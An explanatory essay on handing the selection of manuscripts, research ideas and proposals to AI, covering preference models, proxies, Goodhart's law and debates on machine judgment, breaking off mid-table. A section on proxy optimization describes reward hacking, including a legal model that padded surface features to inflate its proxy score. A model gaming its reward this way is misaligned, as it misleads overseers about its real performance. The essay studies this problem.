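# Delegating Judgment to AI and the Selection of Ideas

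## What it means to hand over the selection of ideas

Delegating the selection of ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system choose which plans, research projects or works of art receive attention, money or further work. People have long left much of this choice to others, such as editors, grant panels and curators. Search engines and recommender systems (programs that rank items by each user's predicted response) took over some of it in the early days of the internet. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now write, answer questions and evaluate material that used to need a human reader. People disagree about whether such systems judge well, and about what would be lost even if they did.

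An editor may have a slush pile of a thousand unsolicited manuscripts and time to read twenty. In Publishers Weekly's *Trilogy Launches AI-Powered Manuscript Assessment Tool for Publishers*, Alex Dare, who runs the software company Trilogy, says an average commissioning editor gets through a couple of manuscripts a day. At that rate, the editor would need two weeks to read twenty and about two years to read the whole pile. Dare also says that between 94% and 97% of manuscripts never find a publisher. If the pile is typical and the editor picks twenty at random, she should expect to find about one publishable book.

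Trilogy's Manuscript AI scores a manuscript in minutes. It estimates sales by comparing the text with twenty years of bestsellers in the genre, predicts the star rating readers would give, and produces an overall score out of 100. It also checks the fit with the genre and its usual style, so a thriller in long, flowery sentences loses marks. The screen displays advice to editors to add "a human touch" and not to follow the scores blindly. Publishers have been wary of such tools. Friedman reported in *AI & the Slush Pile* that they were experimenting a lot but had not implemented any yet. Still, an editor who has time to read only twenty manuscripts has an obvious reason to start with the twenty that score highest.

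### Generation, selection and judgment

Manuscript AI handles selection, the choice of which candidate ideas go forward, but writes nothing and leaves generation, the production of those candidates, to authors. These roles can also be reversed. In *Confessions of an AI Editor* (The Nation, 2026), Diya Isha describes working for a startup founder who thought "the taste of selection" was the only real virtue in editing and gave the rest to an AI tool. Ideally, for the founder, every text would arrive with the changes already marked, and the editor would press "Accept" or "Reject". The Scottish literary magazine Extra Teeth (2026), which has sixteen places per issue, refuses any work written with AI. That rule governs generation, so a magazine could adopt it and still use a program to sort submissions.

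Judgment here means deciding which option is better or worth pursuing when no rule or test settles the matter. Choosing between two novels takes judgment, but selecting moves in the board game Go does not have to, because each game has a winner. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, needed no human opinion about good moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and kept what won, as Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) recount in *Machine culture*.

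Practical judgment concerns what to do. A town council that must either raise a flood wall or move the houses behind it can measure the water, but it cannot learn from the measurements how much safety is worth the loss of a neighborhood. Scientific judgment concerns what is worth finding out and how. A biologist with money for one of two experiments has to choose before seeing either result. Aesthetic judgment concerns which work is artistically better, such as which of two endings a novel should have. Decisions often involve more than one kind of judgment. An editor asks whether a book is good and whether her firm should pay for it, and a sales forecast helps much more with the second question than with the first.

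### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a judgment one could have made oneself. It comes in degrees, and the example of the editor's pile shows what the editor still has to do at each degree.

| The machine | What it does with the thousand manuscripts | What the editor still does |
|---|---|---|
| filters | removes those below a threshold | reads and chooses among the rest |
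| ranks | puts them all in order | decides how far down to read |
| advises | recommends accepting or rejecting each one | follows or overrides the advice |
| decides subject to veto | sends out the decisions unless she objects in time | stops the ones she disagrees with |
| decides without review | sends out the decisions | nothing, short of withdrawing the program |

Engineers have used scales like this since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels between full human control and full automation. In the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3, recommends one at level 4, and allows a limited time for a veto at level 6. The list has no level for ranking, although ranking is probably the most common way software now selects ideas.

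Filtering sits near the bottom of the engineers' scale, which seems right for an operator choosing among five valve settings but wrong for an editor with a slush pile. If the program removes 980 manuscripts and the editor reads only the remaining twenty, nobody reviews the 980 rejections. A ranking has the same effect if she stops at the twentieth place. How much she has delegated therefore depends less on who makes the final choice than on whether anyone looks at the rejects. She could regain some control with little effort by reading a few of them at random each month.

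That remedy fits a wider criticism of the ten levels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other, when good design can provide a lot of both. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep a single scale but define it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers choose the level, and that a more capable system need not be more independent. So evidence that machines can judge manuscripts would not show how much of that judgment an editor should delegate to them.

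### Selection and cultural evolution

One editor's choices affect a few authors. The larger worry is what happens when people hand millions of such choices to machines. The usual framework for studying this is cultural evolution, which looks at how culture changes as people copy some things and drop others. Brinkmann and colleagues define culture as information that can affect behavior and that individuals acquire from one another. It evolves through variation (different ideas and practices exist), transmission (people learn them from others) and selection (some become more common because more people adopt them). Their examples come from Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideals changed selection.

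Evolutionists use "selection" to mean not a single act, like an editor's choice, but the net result of many acts, including some that nobody thinks of as choices, such as humming one tune and forgetting another. A selector (any person, institution or program that decides which ideas go forward) matters to cultural evolution to the extent that its decisions change what other people encounter and copy.

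Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now affect all three processes. Image generators add variation, chatbots transmit what earlier people wrote, and recommender systems change which ideas survive without adding new ones. How much machines affect each process differs by field. In language, according to *Technohybridism* (2026), machines supply new variants while people and institutions still select among them.

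The British psychologist Susan Blackmore draws a more radical conclusion from the idea of the replicator, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for information that gets copied. Genes were the first replicator. When human ancestors learned to imitate, the things they imitated, such as songs, skills and stories, became a second, which Dawkins named memes. Bodies that genes had built thus became machinery for copying memes. In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, Blackmore (2010) argues that the same step is happening again, as computers that people built to store and spread memes become the machinery for a third replicator.

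Blackmore's test for a third replicator is whether machines do the copying, varying and selecting. Printing moved the copying from hands to presses, but people still chose what to print. Search engines matter so much to her because they begin to move the choosing to machines as well. When commenters pressed her for a definition, she offered "information copied, varied and selected by machine" in *Temes*. She conceded that very little material met it at the time, since people had made nearly everything online and other people had decided whether to pass it on. In the 2018 abstract of a talk, *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI*, she wrote that she believed the third replicator, which she was by then calling "tremes", was already emerging.

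Critics have attacked the word "replicator" more than the observation about machines. The philosopher John Wilkins argues in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009) that Dawkins generalized from one special case, the gene, which cells copy accurately and in discrete units, and that culture has almost nothing like it. In Dawkins's example of wearing a baseball cap backwards, nobody can say how many degrees of rotation count as the same meme. Wilkins thinks evolution needs only things that produce offspring resembling themselves. Machines that did so would be new only in the sense that every species is new, so they would not begin a third age of evolution. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) questions whether Darwinian selection applies to culture at all, because the theory assumes that variation arises at random, whereas people think up new ideas with a purpose.

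I think these objections succeed against the grander claim that a new form of life is arising. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that control over culture shifts with control over selection, because that claim doesn't depend on the existence of replicators. It depends only on the fact that what gets chosen affects what people copy next.

Moltbook is now another place to look for culture that machines select for themselves. It is a social network where AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) post, comment and vote without human users. It had over two million registered agents when *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) described it. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted away from the character they had declared. These changes look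 like selection, but *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the votes carried little signal, that agents hardly ever argued and that information seldom left the platform. Changes to hard limits in the agents' instructions altered their behavior overnight. In early 2026, then, agents responded to one another's votes, but the votes did little to sort good ideas from bad, and people could still redirect the whole network by editing the agents' instruction file.

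### The argument that people would stop steering

The worry about culture can be reconstructed as an argument in five steps. Most of the material comes from Blackmore and from Brinkmann and colleagues, but neither sets it out in this form.

1. Ideas outnumber the attention available for them, so something must select.
2. Machines can select.
3. People will let machines select wherever machines are cheaper or better.
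4. What is selected shapes later ideas and people's own standards.
5. So people stop steering their culture.

The first premise follows almost from arithmetic alone, and AI strengthens it by making text easier to produce. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) models the effect on academic journals. With a fixed number of editors and reviewers, rising submissions force a journal towards longer delays or lower standards. However, the premise does not require the selector to exercise judgment, since an editor could choose submissions by lottery.

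A lottery also shows that the second premise is easy to satisfy as stated, since any program can pick twenty manuscripts out of a thousand. Picking the right twenty is much harder, and whether a program can make the right choices may depend on whether it is choosing among flood walls, experiments or novels.

The third premise may hold even if the program is only cheaper than the editor. A publisher only has to believe that using it is better than leaving 980 manuscripts unread, not that it has better taste. Blackmore (2015), in *The Next Replicator*, predicts that people in general will give way because we want what machines give us "far too much not to swap it for our independence," but she offers no measurements to support this. Extra Teeth shows that some institutions will pay to keep machines out, though a magazine with sixteen places per issue can do so more easily than a platform with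 millions of uploads.

The fourth premise has the best evidence. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared thirty small populations over five generations of eight participants each. Fifteen of the populations had three machines in the first generation and none afterwards. Strategies that people seldom found alone, but could easily learn and pass on, persisted after the machines had gone. Something similar happened in professional Go, where the quality of moves barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In both cases, the machines mainly found ideas rather than choosing among other people's, and there was a clear measure of success. On selection itself, Brinkmann and colleagues describe a loop in which recommender systems promote what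 users respond to and creators then make what they expect the systems to promote.

The Go players' moves also cast doubt on the conclusion. Players began to make moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's own, which one would hardly expect of people who had stopped choosing for themselves.

More generally, step 5 follows from the first four only if people cannot or will not correct the selector when they dislike its choices. Often they can. People who are guided by machines also choose which ones to use, and developers train many systems on human choices through preference models, which predict which of two options people would prefer. Someone who sets the standard and can change it still controls the selection, even if a program applies the standard a million times a day. Ordinary users, however, may never be in that position.

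It is also unclear how much people steered culture to begin with. Hans-Cees Speel, replying to Blackmore, pointed out that institutions already produce many results that nobody foresaw or wanted, and he saw machines as no different. Blackmore herself denies that anyone can control a vast evolutionary process from inside it. If steering means control over where culture ends up, people have probably never had it. The argument is worth testing under a weaker definition, in which people steer to the extent that their considered views about what is good affect what survives.

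### Two kinds of loss

Complaints about machine selection often treat two losses as one, though they have different remedies. The first occurs when the machine judges badly. A program that scores novels by their likeness to past bestsellers may rate an original book so low that it is overlooked, which leaves the author, the publisher and the readers worse off. A better program would reduce this loss, and a perfect one would eliminate it.

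The other concern would remain even if the machine judged well. Suppose the program picked exactly the twenty manuscripts that the editor would have chosen after two years of careful reading. She still has not done the reading, and over time she may lose the ability to do it. She may be unable to say why these twenty deserve publication, except that the program chose them. She may also have wanted to find them herself. Shneiderman lists piano playing and baking among activities where "the goal is in the doing", and Feng and colleagues allow that some tasks have intrinsic value for the person who does them, even when an agent could take over. She may also lose autonomy, in the sense of governing her life by reasons she accepts as her own.

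A rough way to tell the losses apart is to ask whether each would shrink if the program improved, though the answer is not always clear. An editor's fading skill is a loss in itself if reading well was part of what made her work worthwhile, but it is also a practical danger because she becomes less able to notice the program's mistakes. Loss of variety is hard to classify for a different reason. A program could serve each publisher well and still leave readers worse off if every publisher used it and they all published the same kind of book.

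The fourth premise makes the test harder to apply over long periods. People need a standard that does not come from the machine to tell whether it judges well. If editors and readers form their taste from what the machine lets through, they may come to approve of its choices for that reason, and their approval would then be poor evidence that it had chosen well.

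## How a machine learns a standard from past choices

An editor can train a program to apply her taste without explaining it, by supplying a record of what she accepted and rejected. The program then looks for whatever distinguishes the two groups. Most machine selectors get their standard in roughly this way, though the record may instead contain a viewer's clicks or a journal's decisions.

### From choices to scores

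A preference model usually learns from pairs of options and a record of which one somebody preferred in each pair. Comparing two stories is easier than scoring each out of 100, and it avoids the problem that one reader's 70 is another's 85.

The next step turns these wins and losses into a score for each option. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If options A and B have scores sA and sB, then

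P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls this kind of model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Such a model can pick out the best manuscript in a bad pile, but its scores don't show that the pile is bad.

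Running the formula backwards gives the scores. If 73 of 100 readers preferred A to B, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. If 73 of 100 also preferred B to C, then A scores about 2 above C, and the model predicts that 88% of readers would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared them. With thousands of pairs, a computer starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them step by step until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

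A preference model scores manuscripts with a neural network that takes the text as input. Training adjusts the network to pick up features of the text that tend to go with being chosen, so it can also score manuscripts that no editor has read. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, for ranking, the scores don't have to be accurate as long as they are in the right order.

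However, some patterns of taste do not fit on a single scale. Suppose two thirds of readers prefer novel A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which can happen when readers care about different things. If the record contains all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives every novel the same score. If nobody compared C with A, the best fit predicts that 80% of readers would choose A over C, though two thirds would choose C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves in general that when preferences do not fit the formula, the scores depend on which pairs went into the record. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore has some influence over the standard the machine learns.

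Once the model can score new options, an editor can use it as a filter, and a developer can use it to train a generator. The generator produces several candidates, the preference model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce candidates like those that scored well. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research ideas this way, using a judge that had learned from citations. The judge compared each idea in a batch with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A batch of eight ideas would take 28 comparisons, which a program can make far more easily than a professor can.

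### Clicks and written criteria

A recommender system learns from what people do, whether or not they meant to express a judgment. If it predicts that someone will watch nine minutes of one video and four of another, it ranks the first one higher. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains that platforms want to keep users and earn money, and that they target engagement, such as likes, replies and watch time, as a convenient stand-in for both.

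People presumably get something out of what they engage with, as the essay grants, but they may click out of curiosity or irritation as easily as approval. Users also cannot click on what the system never showed them, so it has little data on the items it previously scored low. Platforms can change what the system optimizes for while keeping most of its design. YouTube has used satisfaction surveys since 2017, and Spotify added a measure of fairness to give new artists a chance against established ones. Polis, a discussion platform that Taiwan has used to debate Uber regulation, favors statements likely to build agreement across groups with different opinions.

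An LLM can also select without any record of choices. The editor writes down her criteria, such as a distinctive voice and no stock characters, and asks the LLM to apply them. This is quick, and she can change the standard by changing a sentence. But her instructions leave a great deal open, such as how distinctive the voice must be, and the LLM's earlier training determines the rest. A model trained on her verdicts can pick up preferences she never put into words, but it needs many examples, and she can't change its standard by editing a sentence.

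The evidence is mixed on whether models trained on past outcomes judge better than prompted LLMs. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had models guess which of four tiers of journal had published an idea in management research. LLMs given an expert's written criteria were right 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. A small model trained on past outcomes was right 59% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the models only had to say which of two ideas did better, with a trained model scoring 84% and the best prompted one 79%. Prompted LLMs could apparently compare ideas fairly well but were poor at judging where journals set the cutoffs between tiers. On citations, Tong and colleagues found almost no gap between their best trained judge and the strongest general-purpose LLM.

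A middle way is for a program to derive written criteria from cases whose outcomes people already know. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for judges of AI agents, and argues that a judge without known outcomes to check against can start to reward fluent writing. An editor could do something similar by asking an LLM to draft criteria from her past decisions and then correcting the draft. She could then at least read the standard before using it.

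### How a weak proxy can still help

Clicks, citations, sales and even an editor's own past verdicts are proxies for quality. A selector's loss from relying on a proxy depends on how closely the proxy correlates with quality and how hard anyone optimizes for it.

Suppose quality is a single number, and quality and the proxy both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a correlation of 0.5. In a pile of 100 manuscripts, the highest proxy score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of that manuscript is the correlation times its score, or about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The other half of its apparent lead comes from luck and from whatever else the proxy picks up. The chance that it is worse than the average manuscript is about 8%.

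On its own, the proxy does only as well as an editor with perfect taste who reads six manuscripts at random and keeps the best. It is much more useful as a filter. Suppose the same editor has time to read twenty manuscripts from a slush pile of a thousand. If she picks the twenty at random, the best will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If she reads the twenty with the highest proxy scores, the best will be about 2.9 above average, not far short of the 3.2 she could expect from reading all thousand. A program much less accurate than she is can therefore improve her choice a good deal, as long as she makes the final choice herself.

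### What happens when authors aim at the score

These figures assume that authors keep writing as before. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 authors learn what the program scores highly, perhaps sentences of a certain length, and revise until their scores rise by three standard deviations with no change in quality. One of the ten will now almost always win. The winning manuscript's expected score rises from 2.5 to about 4.5, but its expected quality falls from 1.25 to about 0.8, because the program is in effect choosing the highest-scoring of ten manuscripts instead of the highest-scoring of 100. If the revisions also lowered the quality of each of the ten manuscripts by one standard deviation, the expected winner would be slightly worse than the average manuscript before any revisions.

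If all 100 authors raised their scores by the same amount without lowering quality, the ranking would not change, and they would only have wasted their time. The harm in the first case comes from authors gaming the score unequally, so the program selects partly for willingness to game it. Researchers who rewrite papers to get better AI reviews create the same problem for journals.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the problem: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A high correlation gives less protection than one might expect, as a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A generator produces three kinds of output:

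| Output | How often it occurs at first | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| a rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88 across the generator's initial outputs, which most people would consider excellent. But the rare trick has the highest score, so a generator trained to maximize the score produces the worst output every time. Someone who checked the proxy on a random sample of fifty initial outputs would have seen the trick about once.

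A generator in training searches for high scores far more persistently than most authors do. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model had learned to produce as many of these features as the length limit on its answers allowed, but its legal reasoning had not improved.

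Training can also make a generator's output worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. Training often helps before that stage. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it, a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but no longer does once the generator produces kinds of output unlike those the preference model learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in 2023 when they measured trained generators with a stronger second model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

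Whether selecting harder eventually does damage depends largely on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. In the normal example, a bigger pile always gives a better expected winner. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, when very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the top of the ranking fills with candidates whose scores are mostly error. Further selection then becomes useless or, in the worst case, lowers the expected quality.

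Developers commonly respond by penalizing the generator for moving too far from its starting point, which keeps it among outputs where the scores are informative. They can also collect new human judgments of the trained generator's outputs, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. Similarly, an editor who suspects that authors are tailoring their work to her program can read some of the high-scoring submissions without looking at the scores, then retrain the program on her decisions.

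### Whether calculation can amount to judgment

Some critics think no proxy, however good, would make a program capable of judgment. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does. He wrote that its decision would be "nothing more than a determined calculation", in a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024).

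In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He was replying to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had read his book, as people often do, as saying that machines would never be clever enough. Weizenbaum argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He allowed that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might even get some right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Because his conclusion was about what people ought to delegate, no test of a computer's accuracy could refute it.

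The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and in *Reckoning and Judgment*, an abstract for a talk on the same theme. In the abstract, he calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". His Scientific American essay *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* explains the difference with a cup of coffee. If the cup appeared to leap two inches, Smith would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because he holds his perceptions answerable to a world in which cups do not leap. He thinks a system with judgment must care whether it has got the world right and must have something at stake.

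This dispute is partly about words. On the definition used here, a program that ranks novels is answering a question of judgment. Its answer is not bad just because it was calculated. If a calculation reliably reproduced an excellent editor's choices, the books it chose would be just as good.

Smith's argument also has a testable implication, that reckoning will fail where a case departs from the record in a way that anyone who understood the subject would notice. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports one such failure, in which surgical ink beside harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma. A dermatologist knows that ink isn't part of the mole, but the program had presumably learned only that ink and melanoma often appeared in the same photographs.

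These cases do not show that every system will keep making such mistakes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks Smith's argument still holds for LLMs, since they have no self for which anything is at stake. But she also counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning. If every new success counts as reckoning, the distinction between reckoning and judgment is little help in predicting which tasks machines will fail at, and we have to test them on each task.

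The best reply to Smith starts from his own remark that "Not everything that is important can be said." The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the same observation in 1966, that "We can know more than we can tell", and the economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), used it to explain why computers had taken over some jobs and not others. Programmers could not write rules for skills that nobody could describe. A model can learn such skills from examples instead, because an editor who cannot explain her taste still leaves a record of it in what she accepts and rejects. In management research, a model trained on outcomes did much better than LLMs with written criteria, which suggests that such records can contain a standard that experts had failed to write down.

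A record of past choices can reveal a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was good. If a publisher spent thirty years turning down novels by women, its record would be consistent, and a model trained on it would learn the prejudice along with the taste. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on what journals accepted may inherit a bias towards incremental work. Past choices also can't show how to judge a book unlike any that came before, which is where an editor's judgment matters most.

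The reply also doesn't help the author who wants to know why the publisher turned her down. An editor can give reasons for her to dispute, but a score of 3.1 gives her none. Weizenbaum anticipated this problem in 1972, in a passage that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*. He argued that once no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", there is no basis for challenging it. A publisher could partly address the complaint by making a named editor answer for every rejection, but the editor would have to read the manuscripts to do so honestly, and the publisher bought the program because the editor has no time to read them.

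## Whether AI can make practical judgments

An editor deciding which books her firm should publish needs a forecast of how each one will sell. She also needs to know how much a success would be worth to the firm and how much a failure would hurt it. AI can help with the forecast, but it is less clear whether it can judge what those outcomes would mean for the firm.

### Forecasts and payoffs

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate prediction, which estimates what state the world is in, from judgment, which works out what each action would be worth in each state. Choosing the better option takes both, so they use "judgment" more narrowly than usual. Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. The bank refuses if it knows the payment is fraudulent, but if there is a 5% chance of fraud, it has to know how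 much it would lose by paying a thief and how much by embarrassing an honest customer.

The editor's decision can be written as a short formula. Suppose that rejecting a novel leaves the firm where it was, a payoff of S = 0. A success earns R = 100 and a failure earns r = −40, in thousands of dollars. If v is the chance of success, she should publish when

vR + (1 − v)r > S

With these numbers, v must be above 40/140, or about 0.29. If a failure would also lose the firm some goodwill among booksellers, and she puts the whole loss at 100, the threshold rises to 0.5. A forecast of 40% therefore favors publishing on the first valuation and rejecting on the second. More sales data might move the forecast to 38% or 43%, but she could not use it to determine which value of r was right.

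Agrawal and colleagues apply the same formula to a harder case, in which the decision maker has not yet worked out the payoffs. In their model, v is the chance, before she has thought about the payoffs, that the risky action would turn out well in a given state of the world, rather than the chance of an event. Suppose two states are equally likely, v is 0.4 in each, and the risky action pays either 100 or −100. A machine that identifies the state perfectly is worth nothing to her on its own, because the risky action has an expected payoff of −20 in both states and she plays safe whichever state it identifies.

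If she can work out the payoffs without effort but has no machine, she gains only when the risk is good in both states, and she averages 16. If she also has the machine, she averages 40. In this example, better prediction makes knowing the payoffs more valuable.

The model assumes that only humans can work out payoffs, so it can't show that humans will keep the valuing and leave the forecasting to machines, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from it. Agrawal and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that, beyond rudimentary experiments, there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function", meaning to infer how much a person values each outcome. That argument was reasonable before LLMs could read a description of what somebody likes.

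### Learning what people value

In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether an LLM could make practical judgments. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks for researchers. Each participant wrote a paragraph advising a friend on which tasks to pick for them, then ranked 50 tasks that varied in pay, length and content. One participant wanted no tasks about animals because an earlier task had shown upsetting material without warning, which a ranking of 50 tasks might never have revealed.

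An LLM then turned each paragraph into payoffs. It assigned 1 to the participant's favorite task and 0 to the task that seemed to suit them least. For every other task, it considered a gamble between those two and estimated what chance of getting the favorite would make the gamble as good to the participant as having the task for certain. If the answer was 70%, the task was worth 0.7. Payoffs in this form can be used directly in a calculation like the editor's. For example, a 50% chance of a task worth 0.9, and otherwise a task worth 0, is worth 0.45, which is more than a certain task worth 0.4.

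Checking these numbers was difficult because the participants' rankings were unreliable. Sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes about 39 moves on average, but the final lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Most people had arranged their favorites and left the rest mostly in place. MBA students ranking 31 companies for a semester-long project did the same, though to a lesser extent. The LLM's order matched the participants' far better than chance, and it matched best for those who had made the most moves. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from the participants' haste.

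Two days later, 704 of the participants returned to choose between tasks that three methods had assigned to them, without knowing which method had produced which task. One method used the LLM's payoffs, one used people's own rankings, and one let each person apply for a single task. When few people wanted the same tasks, the LLM's match was the least popular. It did better when many people competed for the same tasks, but the match based on people's own rankings was then the most popular. The abstract's claim that participants preferred the LLM's matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition is therefore an overstatement. The methods also allocated tasks by different rules, so participants' choices do not depend only on how well the LLM understood their preferences.

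Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that only people can supply payoffs. An LLM derived usable payoffs for 50 options from a paragraph, at almost no cost. Rusak and colleagues suggest that traveling nurses, who choose among thousands of short hospital contracts, could describe what they want once and let a program compare the contracts. In a later paper, *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make more such markets possible, but leave open whether people would be better off overall.

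The participants already knew roughly what they liked, and each payoff concerned one person. Neither is true of a town choosing between a flood wall and moving the houses behind it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an attempt to automate medical ethics with a program called MedEthEx. An ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked the response she thought right. The program then searched for a procedure that reproduced her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the one who trained it. An LLM could collect payoffs from every resident of the town, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh those who would lose their homes against those who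 would pay for the wall.

### Agreement with human raters

Few studies of LLMs as practical judges examine where the payoffs come from. Most compare an LLM's verdicts with those of human raters, which is inexpensive and doesn't require waiting for payoffs. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), ten recent LLMs scored creative proposals on the same criteria as a human panel, and their scores correlated with the panel's at between 0.40 and 0.57. These correlations would make an LLM a useful filter if the panel's scores were the quality that mattered. However, the LLMs' average scores ranged from 4.53 to 6.14 on a seven-point scale, so with a pass mark of 5, an average proposal would fail with the strictest LLM and pass easily with the most lenient.

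Such agreement can reduce the work of judging advertising contests. Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, used data on 74,436 ideas from 153 contests and combined an LLM with a model trained on experts' past ratings and clients' final choices. They estimate that this could cut the experts' effort by 28.4%. They attribute only 3.8% of that reduction to the LLM's output and the rest to giving more weight to the experts whose scores matched what clients wanted. With the LLM, five of ten experts became redundant, compared with three without it. The experts the LLM could imitate best were not necessarily the worst, so a firm that dismissed them could lose good judges.

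Agreement can also rise because people copy the AI. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures, in which 228 screeners, including 72 experts, decided which of 48 health proposals should advance to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4 (an LLM OpenAI released in 2023), and some also saw its reasons. Screeners who worked alone agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of cases, compared with 73% for those who saw only its recommendation and 75% for those who also saw its reasons.

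GPT-4's reasons influenced screeners most on subjective criteria, such as whether a proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on one of these criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read its reasons. Experts were as susceptible as students. Lane and colleagues warn that such reasons are plausible text and don't reveal how the LLM reached its verdict. Nobody knew which proposals deserved to pass, so the experiment can't show whether screeners were learning from GPT-4 or being misled by it.

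GPT-4's advice made screeners about 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal, partly because of the cutoff the researchers chose. GPT-4 gave each proposal a percentage score on each criterion, and the researchers set the cutoff for passing at 75% because the organizers wanted to remove more than half of the entries. If the scores were real probabilities, that cutoff would imply that passing a weak proposal was three times as bad as rejecting a good one. This would be an odd valuation for a first round, since later judges can still reject a weak proposal but will never see a good one that the screeners rejected. Lane and colleagues say that the scores were not true probabilities and that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, but it still determined how strict the advice was.

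MIT Solve has since adopted AI screening. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved screening time in 2025, when the organization received more than 2,900 applications, without lowering quality. AI help also brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts, especially when the reviewers were novices. But the paper warns that the AI's persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. Measuring agreement with experts would not reveal that loss if the experts would have dismissed the same ideas.

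### Better outcomes

A stronger test is to have people and machines make predictions before anyone knows the answer. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products they want made. The projects had launched after the LLMs' training data ended. Each LLM read summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more, judging each pair once in each order. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers.

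| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM | 0.74 | 79% |
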